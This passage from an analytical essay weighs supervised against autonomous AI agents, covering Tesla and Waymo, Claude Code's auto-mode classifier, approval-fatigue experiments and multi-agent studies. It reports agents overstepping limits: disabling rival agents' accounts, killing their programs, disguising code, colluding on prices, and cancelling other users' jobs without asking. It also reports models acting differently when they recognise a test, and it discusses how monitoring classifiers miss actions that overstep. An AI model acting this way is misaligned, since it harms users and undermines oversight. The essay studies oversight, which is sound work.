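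Tesla still had to go through a stage with safety monitors, despite its much larger supply of data. In October 2025, Musk expected to remove them from large parts of Austin by the end of the year. The following August, Bonk (2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be running without them, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Tesla's business model gave it an advantage over Waymo because customers pay for the supervised stage. Tesla had 1.74 million FSD subscriptions by the end of September 2026, and more than 75% of its new cars in North America came with one, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report on the company's quarterly results. Waymo sells rides, so it needs passengers as well as working cars. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found from the state regulator's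 data that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger.

*Regulation and liability* also favoured Tesla at first. A licensed driver remains responsible for a Level 2 car, and Tesla states in its filings that FSD (Supervised) "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla could therefore sell the product widely, and by September it was available in nine EU countries. Removing the driver raises the legal questions that the supervised product had avoided. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have drivers because of California's rules, and that the company has expanded mostly in Texas and Florida, where there are fewer obstacles. Waymo, by contrast, already runs driverless cars in California.

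Reliability may be a bigger constraint than rules, however. On Tesla's July earnings call, managers called it the key to expansion, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Tesla has since reversed several of its original choices. Its taxis run only inside fixed boundaries, and it operates a fleet of its own. It has also designed a car, the Cybercab, with no steering wheel or pedals for a supervisor to use. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards, 苏 reports.

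Tesla still sells cars to individuals. It began taking orders for the Cybercab in November at $29,990, plus a compulsory $299 a month for autonomy, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). Google made its main reversal in 2013, before it had sold any supervised cars, so it had no customers to compensate and no old computers to support.

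### Where the two companies stand

By late 2026, both companies carried passengers without a driver, but at very different scales.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless service | 14 cities (September) | 8 cities in Texas and Florida (November) |
| Distance without a driver | 271.3 million miles (to the end of June) | Nearly 2 million miles (to the end of September) |
| Recent activity | 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September | More than 1,000 taxis in operation (December), possibly including some with drivers |
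| Injury crashes per million driverless miles | 0.67 | No comparable figure |

The count of Waymo's cities comes from *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026); *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Both companies are still growing by expanding their service areas. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week in October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla enlarged its Austin area by 56% in December, to 689 square miles (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%*, 2026). Cars Tesla has sold to customers still need a supervising driver, though the company promises to change this in 2027.

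Tesla also announced in December that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include miles with a supervisor. Getting from 2 million driverless miles to 10 million in nine weeks would require growth of about 20% a week. Tesla reported double-digit weekly growth in the fall, so all 10 million miles could be driverless, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether they were.

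Waymo's safety record is much easier to assess. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers would have had 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58.

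These are the company's own calculations, and the human figures leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review but that analysts see limits in data from pre-mapped urban roads. The large gap in injury crashes is convincing for the streets Waymo serves. Deaths are too rare to estimate a separate rate with much confidence.

Tesla said in July that its taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", but did not define "notable" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If it means that somebody was hurt, human drivers in Waymo's cities would average about 1.4 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 24% of the time. The claim is compatible with driving far better than a person or about as well. Two million miles would be more informative, since the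 expected number of injury crashes would be between seven and eight at the human rate and one or two at Waymo's. Tesla has to report crashes to the same regulator as Waymo, so a proper comparison should become possible as its mileage grows.

### Limits by approval and limits by domain

Tesla and Waymo both started with bounded systems but limited them in different ways. Tesla's car could go almost anywhere, but it relied on a weak form of human approval, in which a driver watched the car and could step in. Waymo limited the domain instead, running its cars without a driver but only in certain places. The option-value view is that developers should start with bounded systems, but it doesn't cover which kind of limit to use.

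The car insurer from the earlier examples could have an AI draft decisions on every kind of claim for a clerk to approve, or it could let an agent settle cracked-windshield claims under $500 without a clerk. Suppose a windshield claim turns out to involve an injured passenger. A clerk would probably notice and deal with it without a written rule. An agent working alone needs a way to recognise that the claim is outside its domain, stop without paying, and call somebody. An insurer that limits the agent by domain has to build that procedure at the start, whereas one that relies on clerks can put it off until it wants to remove the clerks.

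Tesla's history fits this pattern, because the company added geographic limits when it removed the human supervisor. Supervision and geographic limits can also be combined, as they were when Tesla's taxis carried monitors inside a fixed area. But years of supervised driving on all kinds of roads didn't lead directly to driverless cars that could do the same.

Tesla and Waymo both now run driverless taxis inside fixed boundaries, which fits the convergence view. The older computers in Tesla's cars support the entrenchment view. Waymo's lead supports the option-value view, but mainly the version that lets a system work alone within a limited domain.

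Comparing two companies is a weak test, though. They chose their own routes, so whatever made Google willing to give up a quick product may also explain its later success. They also differed in sensors, money and what they wanted to sell. General Motors' Cruise also started with driverless cars in limited areas, but GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. And if Tesla does make its customers' cars driverless with an update in 2027, the supervised route could almost immediately produce a far larger driverless fleet than Waymo's.

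A software agent's payment can usually wait an hour for a clerk to approve it, while a car at 65 mph can't wait 17 seconds for its driver. Approval is therefore more practical for many agents than for cars, provided the clerk still reads the request. A company that rents its AI model also has no equivalent of 4 million old computers, although it may have old records and connectors.

Domain limits are harder to compare. A car can't leave Austin without crossing a boundary on a map, while an agent with permission to run one program may be able to use it to reach others. But a company can grant or revoke an agent's permissions in seconds. Most agents have nothing like Waymo's human benchmark. The insurer probably doesn't know how many windshield claims its clerks get wrong, so it would have to measure their error rate before it could tell whether the agent was ready for a larger domain.

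## Does human approval survive regular use?

Approval protects people only as long as the approver reads the request. Claude Code is a good test of whether approvers keep reading, because it began with per-action approval and Anthropic has published data on how people used it. Anthropic also says that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them plenty of time to form habits.

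### How the default changed

Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic called "purposefully conservative", did not let users give the agent a large task and walk away. In March 2026, Anthropic previewed auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions. The preview covered only Team plans and required an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

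The classifier reviews actions at roughly the point where the user used to. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without review, because users can inspect the edits later. The classifier must approve most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

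Businesses got the new default later than individual subscribers. In early June, Anthropic (2026) offered auto mode to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they had to set a special option to use it. Anthropic dropped that requirement in July. When the default changed on August 14 for individual and Team plans, Enterprise customers still had to choose auto mode themselves, which gave their administrators time to review it. Anthropic's release notes show that this exception lasted about six weeks. Since September 28, new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan and with every provider, unless someone has set a different mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on individual and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs.

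Ganglani (2026) complains in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that the September change weakened companies' safety without anyone's approval. Anthropic had announced its plan in August, and administrators could set a different mode for everyone. But companies that did nothing got the new default, and the change was one line in a long list in the release notes.

Anthropic reversed one step toward autonomy. On July 1 it released a version that gave users 60 seconds to answer a question from the agent before the agent continued without them. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, calls this a misfeature. Anthropic turned it off by default two days after the release. Since a later change, when the agent attempts a dangerous deletion in auto mode, Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer and refuses the deletion if none comes.

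### What experienced users did

Many users had stopped approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic's February study compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. In the table, a turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
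| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when approvals fall, even if people pay less attention overall. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

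The experienced users may have been unusual from the start. The study covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. They might have preferred autonomy in their first week too. Measuring how experience changes users would require following the same people over time.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls on its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a step in which the agent uses another program. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Another measure was reversibility: 0.8% of the calls, or nearly 8,000, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, though some of these may have been tests. Claude made these judgments and sometimes identified human involvement where there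 was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

Humans were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, and a reviewer would also find a single step hardest to judge in a long task. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although nobody knows whether it stopped at the right moments.

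Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours 50% of the time. In practice, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

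The METR comparison is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it sets the five hours a person would need against the 42 minutes the agent ran. A 50% success rate in a test with no real consequences is also far too low for most unattended work. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how often a model must succeed before people would say it can "handle" a task alone.

If there is an overhang, a default can hold autonomy below what the model allows, and changing the default can raise autonomy without improving the model. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Part of this increase follows by definition, because the old default's permission prompts counted as interruptions.

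### Testing the approvers

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic reported 93% in March, but the two figures may come from different groups of users, so the rise is weak evidence of a decline in attention.

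A better test is to show people a command they should certainly refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

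| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds little even as a second check.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

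The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because they were working in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose from a deleted file. They may also have had trouble telling what belonged in an unfamiliar codebase. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. A programmer protecting her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has measured by how much.

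The classifier's 89% might not hold in ordinary use either. A clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than one that goes slightly beyond what the user asked for. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped in this way, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic wrote at the time that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

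Some evidence from real work, on projects people cared about, points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and users had chosen their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

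A low catch rate also makes human approval harder to justify on cost. The refund firm's clerk, who caught three-quarters of the errors, was worth paying for if each error cost more than about $133. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, each error would have to cost more than about $735. A firm that measured how many errors its approvers caught might drop them even without pressure from competitors.

### Where human attention went

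The same users who approved 97% of permission prompts rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts, and the user knows better than any classifier whether that is what she wants. She may reject a plan because she prefers another approach rather than because she sees a danger, but people who reject two plans in five must be considering at least some of them. This supports the idea that human supervision moved to a level where it works better, rather than disappearing.

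Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed divide their attention in a similar way. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. An engineer at the software company Gusto also goes back to manual approval for production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their examples show that selective approval is possible but not how common it is.

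OpenAI has moved people's attention in the same direction. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads its coding agent Codex, said in an interview that OpenAI automatically scans every pull request, or proposed change to a shared codebase, for security problems (reported by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*). He expects machines to take over checking whether code is correct and secure, and wants people to discuss whether a change is worth making.

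Higher-level review could also decline with regular use. Claude Code has a plan mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Many programmers used to begin with it, but *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) argues that it is no longer the usual first step now that sessions start in auto mode. If people ask for fewer plans, rejecting 39% of them protects less of their work.

Finished code doesn't always get a close reading either. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 projects and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same projects, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since early 2022, while the typical pull request had grown from 85 lines to 124. Reviewers asked for changes in about one in 23 pull requests. Reviewsaur sells a product that makes people answer questions about code before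 approving it, so it benefits from findings that make reviewers look careless. An approver who wrote nothing may still have read every line, but 509 of the approvals arrived faster than anyone could have read the change.

People therefore seem to pay more attention when a decision is rare and depends on what they want. Moving supervision to plans and finished work helps only while there are few of them to review. An engineer who wakes up to three pull requests can read them all, but one who wakes up to 60 again has too many approvals to consider each carefully, and each now requires much more reading.

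### Who wanted the change

Anthropic had commercial reasons to change the default, since customers who pay by usage pay more for longer runs. It also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But those users chose the mode themselves, so they may already have been more productive. Nearly all the safety evidence also comes from Anthropic, including the study of testers, which it designed and paid for.

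But users were avoiding approvals long before Anthropic made the decision for them. By June, almost half of active users in the terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all checks. The engineer at Nuro had begun building his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released one. Switching to auto mode adds a check for users who had already turned the prompts off, and the classifier also reviews commands that the broadest personal rules would have let through.

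OpenAI reports similar behaviour among users of Codex. Its users originally had to choose between frequent approvals and a mode called Full Access, which removes the restrictions. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, annoyance with the approvals pushed people toward Full Access. In April, about a month after Anthropic's preview, OpenAI released a mode in which a separate agent reviews the requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how it works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

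- 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where Codex doesn't need approval.
- 720 needed to go outside it, and each would previously have interrupted the user.
- The reviewing agent approved 713 of those and refused seven.
- Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's human users. A high approval rate doesn't prove that either the agent or the people are careless. OpenAI says the reviewer performed well on tests with dangerous actions, but Trębacz and colleagues, unlike Anthropic, don't compare it with people who saw the same requests.

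Both companies could have tried to improve human approval before replacing it. The Nuro engineer's prototype approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. People who see only a few unusual requests a day might catch far more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's experiment compared auto mode only with the old stream of prompts, so its results are a good reason to abandon that stream, but not to give up on human approval of rare and serious actions. Commercial pressure may have mattered most, since a company that wants its agents to run overnight has little reason to improve a process that interrupts them.

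### What the three views predicted

The convergence view made the clearest prediction of the three. The essay *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* predicted that people would take the human out of the loop once the human stopped contributing, and that competitors would face strong pressure to do so. Anthropic went from a preview to a default in about five months, and its main rival made a similar change. Both changes fit the prediction well, but both companies started with human approval, so the two cases can't show that the starting point made no difference. Competition also replaced slow, inattentive human approval with a fast check that catches more, rather than removing checks altogether.

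The option-value view predicted that people would learn something during the supervised stage and use it to decide what to do next. They did learn that per-action approval catches few dangerous commands, and Anthropic used that finding to justify changing the default. Users can also still decline the new default by returning to manual approval with a keystroke. But when Anthropic announced the change, it named no result that would lead it to restore the old default. Going back therefore depends on individual users and administrators noticing a problem, and users who have stopped reading prompts may also be slow to notice the classifier's mistakes.

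On the entrenchment view, the supervised stage should have left marks on the design that replaced it. A small one is the old mode's name in settings files. Anthropic renamed the mode "Manual" in July, but *Choose a permission mode* still gives its value as `default`, although it is no longer the default. More importantly, both companies put an automated reviewer where the human approver had been. In Claude Code, it reviews most commands before they run. In Codex, it reviews requests to leave the sandbox, because that is where Codex used to stop and ask the user.

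An engineer designing an agent from scratch might also have checked actions just before they ran, since that is the last chance to stop them. An agent that never had human approvals would be a better test. If its developers later added a reviewer at the same point, good engineering would explain its position better than history would.

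## Does supervised use show how autonomous agents will behave?

The option value of starting with supervised tools depends on how much people learn from them. Anthropic learned a lot from Claude Code's supervised stage about the people who approved actions, but it is less clear how much can be learned from such a stage about agents that work without approval.

### What people keep out of the record

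People shape a supervised system's record by choosing its tasks. Suppose the car insurer receives 10,000 claims. Its clerks give the AI the 9,500 ordinary ones and keep the 500 unusual ones, such as those with an injured passenger. The AI gets 1% of the ordinary claims wrong and would get 20% of the unusual ones wrong, but its record shows only the 1%. If it handled every claim alone, it would make 95 mistakes on ordinary claims and 100 on unusual ones. The error rate would nearly double, and more than half of the mistakes would be on a kind of claim the insurer had never seen it handle.

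The insurer could test the AI on the odd claims too, by having it draft decisions that nobody uses. But that tests only the first decision in each case. If the AI misreads a repair estimate, a clerk corrects the figure before anybody calls the garage. An agent working alone would call with the wrong figure and then have to handle the garage's reply. Supervised use therefore produces few examples of what a system does after it makes a mistake that nobody corrects.

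How much of an AI's behavior people filter out depends on which decisions they make. Anthropic classified the decisions in coding sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Those sessions are therefore fairly good evidence of how Claude pursues a goal that a person has set, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it also set the goals.

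Tests can fill some of these gaps, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. Testing agents without approvals also carries risks. In several incidents in 2026, models under test entered real outside systems or otherwise affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026; *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

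### Small errors over long tasks

An AI that gets 99% of its steps right looks excellent to somebody who approves one step at a time. If it has to complete 100 steps alone, and any error ruins the task, its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So it fails nearly two times in three. To succeed 90% of the time, it could make only about one error in 950 steps.

The approver hides some of this difference. If a clerk catches and corrects three-quarters of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error rises to 78%. If an insurer then removed the clerk because of this result, the chance would drop to 37%. If the clerk caught only 13.6% of the errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the chance with her would be 42%, and removing her would make little difference. Careless approval therefore makes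 the supervised record a better guide to what happens without approval, although it gives poor protection.

Even a perfect record can mislead if it is short. An AI that makes mistakes on 1% of steps has about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without one. Someone who has watched an AI complete 300 flawless steps therefore can't confidently rule out that it would fail most 100-step tasks.

The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice their own mistakes. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten before they do any damage, its chance of success returns to about 90%. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks. If one task in ten had ten errors and the rest had none, the average would still be one error per task, but 90% of the tasks would succeed.

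An outside check can stop errors from accumulating altogether. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a faulty step could not enter the finished proof. The agents also had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved results from an earlier version.

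The insurer can automatically check that a settlement's sums add up, but it has no equivalent of Lean for checking that the settlement is fair, for example that the agent relied on the right witness. How far a reliability figure from supervised use applies to autonomous use therefore depends partly on how much of the work a machine can check.

### Agents among other agents

An assistant that works for one person may seldom meet another AI system, so its record contains little about how agents treat each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each member has, such as readiness to accept correction.

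A small experiment shows how individual behaviour can fail to predict a group's results. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model had to spread their requests well enough to complete eight jobs. Each agent's prompt included a random number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Overall, the two kinds of group used the same set of prompts.

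With a model called Sol, groups that shared a number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. The overall share of requests going to the more popular option was almost identical. Anyone who examined the agents one at a time would have found practically no difference. What changed was which agents were in a group together, and agents that had seen the same number tended to crowd into the same choice. (Another model, Haiku, chose the same option whatever number it saw.)

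Anthropic ran a broader set of group experiments in August 2026. In the most dramatic one, three copies of the same model each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, and none knew about the others at first. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

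Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. The problem may therefore disappear with newer models, but a truce isn't always what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original instructions.

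Other experiments turned up quieter failures:

- *Crowding.* Agents sharing a limited job queue checked it up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.
- *Price fixing.* Between three and eight agents sold the same product at the same cost, each under orders to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny.
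- *Unshared facts.* Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as job candidates, when each agent held some facts the others lacked. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

None of these agents was bad at its own job. It is sensible for an agent working alone to check a queue often or to follow a competitor's price. A company that reviewed only one assistant at a time would have little reason to object to either behavior.

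Groups of agents can also do better than their members' individual records suggest. In a search for security flaws, 45 agents with a shared forum built their own tools and specialised. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half the group's flaws were outside the code the separate agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw, but only 12 flaws were found by both, so using both methods was worthwhile.

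However, in simulations of a consultancy and a software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### One agent each or one for everyone

Supervised assistants usually serve one person at a time, and companies could easily keep that arrangement when the assistants become autonomous. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users with different goals who share a limited resource, and compared giving each user their own agent with having a single agent serve everyone. It used 77 scenarios and five models from the Claude, GPT and Qwen families, though it did not test every model in every setting.

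In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers had to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to make room for them. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

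| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent followed this request about twice as often as the separate agents.

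The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message reached its working context in time in only 47–67% of cases.

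More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could use only the shared notes and calendar did better than agents that could also message each other (81% to 70% on the runs that could be compared). Opus 5 often had the facts it needed but booked the urgent patient for a later day because it would not move a routine appointment.

Paliskara and colleagues compared two arrangements in simulations, not companies with different histories, so it is an inference that these gaps result from an inherited design, in which companies gave each person an assistant and never reconsidered when the assistants began to act alone. People may also want separate agents for good reasons, such as privacy or a conflict of interest. A patient might reasonably prefer an agent that works only for her, even if the clinic as a whole would run better with a single shared agent.

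A course by Anthropic gives the inference some support, warning that using AI one person at a time can keep information from the rest of a team. But the gaps don't look like lock-in, because fairly small changes closed several of them. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic result for separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. In the software setting, separate agents reached 97% when they were given the release manager's priorities and told to drop the least important fix.

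For the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that no agent could check out while it had unread messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing changed. But each remedy suited only its own setting, and only someone in charge of the shared system could add it. A public marketplace where agents from several companies meet may have no one in charge.

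### Why a clean record may not carry over

Developers also use their experience with earlier models to judge later ones. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It based this partly on the claim that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones.

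In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but their main reason, the models' limited capabilities, was less reassuring. They did not think safeguards or alignment training were enough to justify that rating. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

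The reason for a clean record matters because a harmless model and a harmful but weak one can produce the same record. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that its model would do serious harm if it could. If a harmful model of this strength would give itself away only 10% of the time during a year of use, a clean year lowers the suspicion to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If a harmful model had a 90% chance of revealing itself during a year of supervised use, a year without incidents would lower the estimated probability that the model is harmful to about 2%. A weaker model will probably cause less harm during that year, but the developer will also learn less about what a stronger model with the same goals would do. A tested safeguard might still work on the next model, but any safety that came from limited capability disappears as soon as the model improves.

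That limit may not last long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate, with wide uncertainty, that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's second review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers risks from AI that automates AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, and its report lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as a limitation.

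A record of use still provides some evidence of how a model will behave. In its March review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its low estimate for Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about the same model doing the same kind of work, but it is much weaker evidence when the next model is stronger, has wider permissions, or works for days among other agents.

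### Which lessons carry over

The best evidence for the supervised stage is that people learned things from it that they could use afterwards. They discovered approval fatigue, for example, and a stronger model doesn't make bored approvers more attentive. They probably read less when they see fewer mistakes. What companies learn about their own staff should therefore hold for several generations of models.

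Real use also produced material for better checks. Anthropic can test every new version of the classifier on its 52 cases of overstepping, so the cases remain useful after the first score is out of date. Even the fight over programming languages began with something Anthropic had seen in deployment and then turned into a repeatable experiment.

Mistakes were also easier to correct while people were around. Cursor's agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. If it had already been working overnight when it learned this, customers could have lost many nights of work before anybody traced the cause.

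Knowledge about people and tasks transfers best from supervised use to autonomous agents, followed by tests that can be repeated. An error rate transfers only to similar work, with a similar model and similar permissions, and using the rate for single steps to estimate the rate for long tasks requires assumptions that somebody has to check. Evidence about one agent is a poor substitute for a trial with several. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, the first kinds of learning are largely independent of the move to autonomy, while learning how agents behave in groups mostly depends on taking at least a small step toward it.

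The car insurer could therefore use its years with clerks to collect odd claims, measure how often the clerks themselves are wrong, and find out which errors cost the most. But to learn how its agent bargains with a garage's agent, it would have to let the two negotiate, preferably starting with a small claim such as a cracked windshield.

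## Can people take work back from agents?

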